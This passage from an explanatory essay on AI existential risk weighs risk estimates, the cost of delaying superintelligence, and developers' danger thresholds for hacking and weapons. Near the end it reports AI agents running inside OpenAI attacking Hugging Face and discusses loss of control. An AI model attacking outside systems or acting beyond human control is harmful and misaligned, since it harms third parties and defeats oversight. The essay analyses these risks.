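or ten billion lives. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. Nobody should hand over the wallet, and one common response is to ignore any probability below some tiny threshold. A 1% chance is far above any sensible threshold, so this isn't a good reason to dismiss AI risk if the chance really is about 1%. It's a better objection to some claims about what one person can achieve. Someone whose career lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average, but no one could tell whether the true reduction was one in a billion or zero.

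A more serious objection is that nobody knows whether the chance is 1%. If you think it is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the average is about 5%, almost all of which comes from the higher estimate. Anyone with a frightening enough story can supply a high estimate, so it matters whether evidence supports the story. A lower bar for danger helps because researchers can test claims about weaker AI. They can measure how well a model hacks or how often agents break rules, and they can find that a fear was exaggerated, as they did in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

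McAleese points out that delaying superintelligence also has a downside, because people would go without its help against other dangers. Natural disasters add little to this downside. He cites an estimate that together they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or 0.0001% a year, while he expects a year of safety research to reduce the risk from AI by one percentage point. Engineered diseases and other new technologies pose a greater risk. By his reasoning, a delay would be a mistake if each extra year without superintelligence raised the other risks by more than about one percentage point.

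Critics also worry that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Swoboda and his co-authors find little evidence of this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They concede some trade-offs, since cleaning biased data does nothing to prevent a takeover. The trade-off is smaller if the danger comes from AI with a modest advantage over people. Requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents, for example, would protect the public now and give people a better chance of noticing something worse.

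### The thresholds developers use

AI companies already set danger thresholds far below superintelligence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs, has two levels for hacking. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model could meet either definition without being better than people at anything else.

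OpenAI first treated a new model as High in hacking in February 2026, as a precaution. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at Critical, the top level. It still released Astra, with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced hacking requests.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons, while CB-2 covers helping to create new and potentially far more destructive ones. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2, but said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

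One weakness of these thresholds is that the companies both write them and decide whether a model has crossed them. Another is that they cover what a model could help a person do much more than what it might do by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so limits on public access could not have stopped them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, considers that second danger. It defines "loss of control" as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The report, published in February, said that AI did not yet have the abilities this would require but was improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The attack on Hugging Face five months later doesn't meet the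 report's definition, because OpenAI could still shut the models down.
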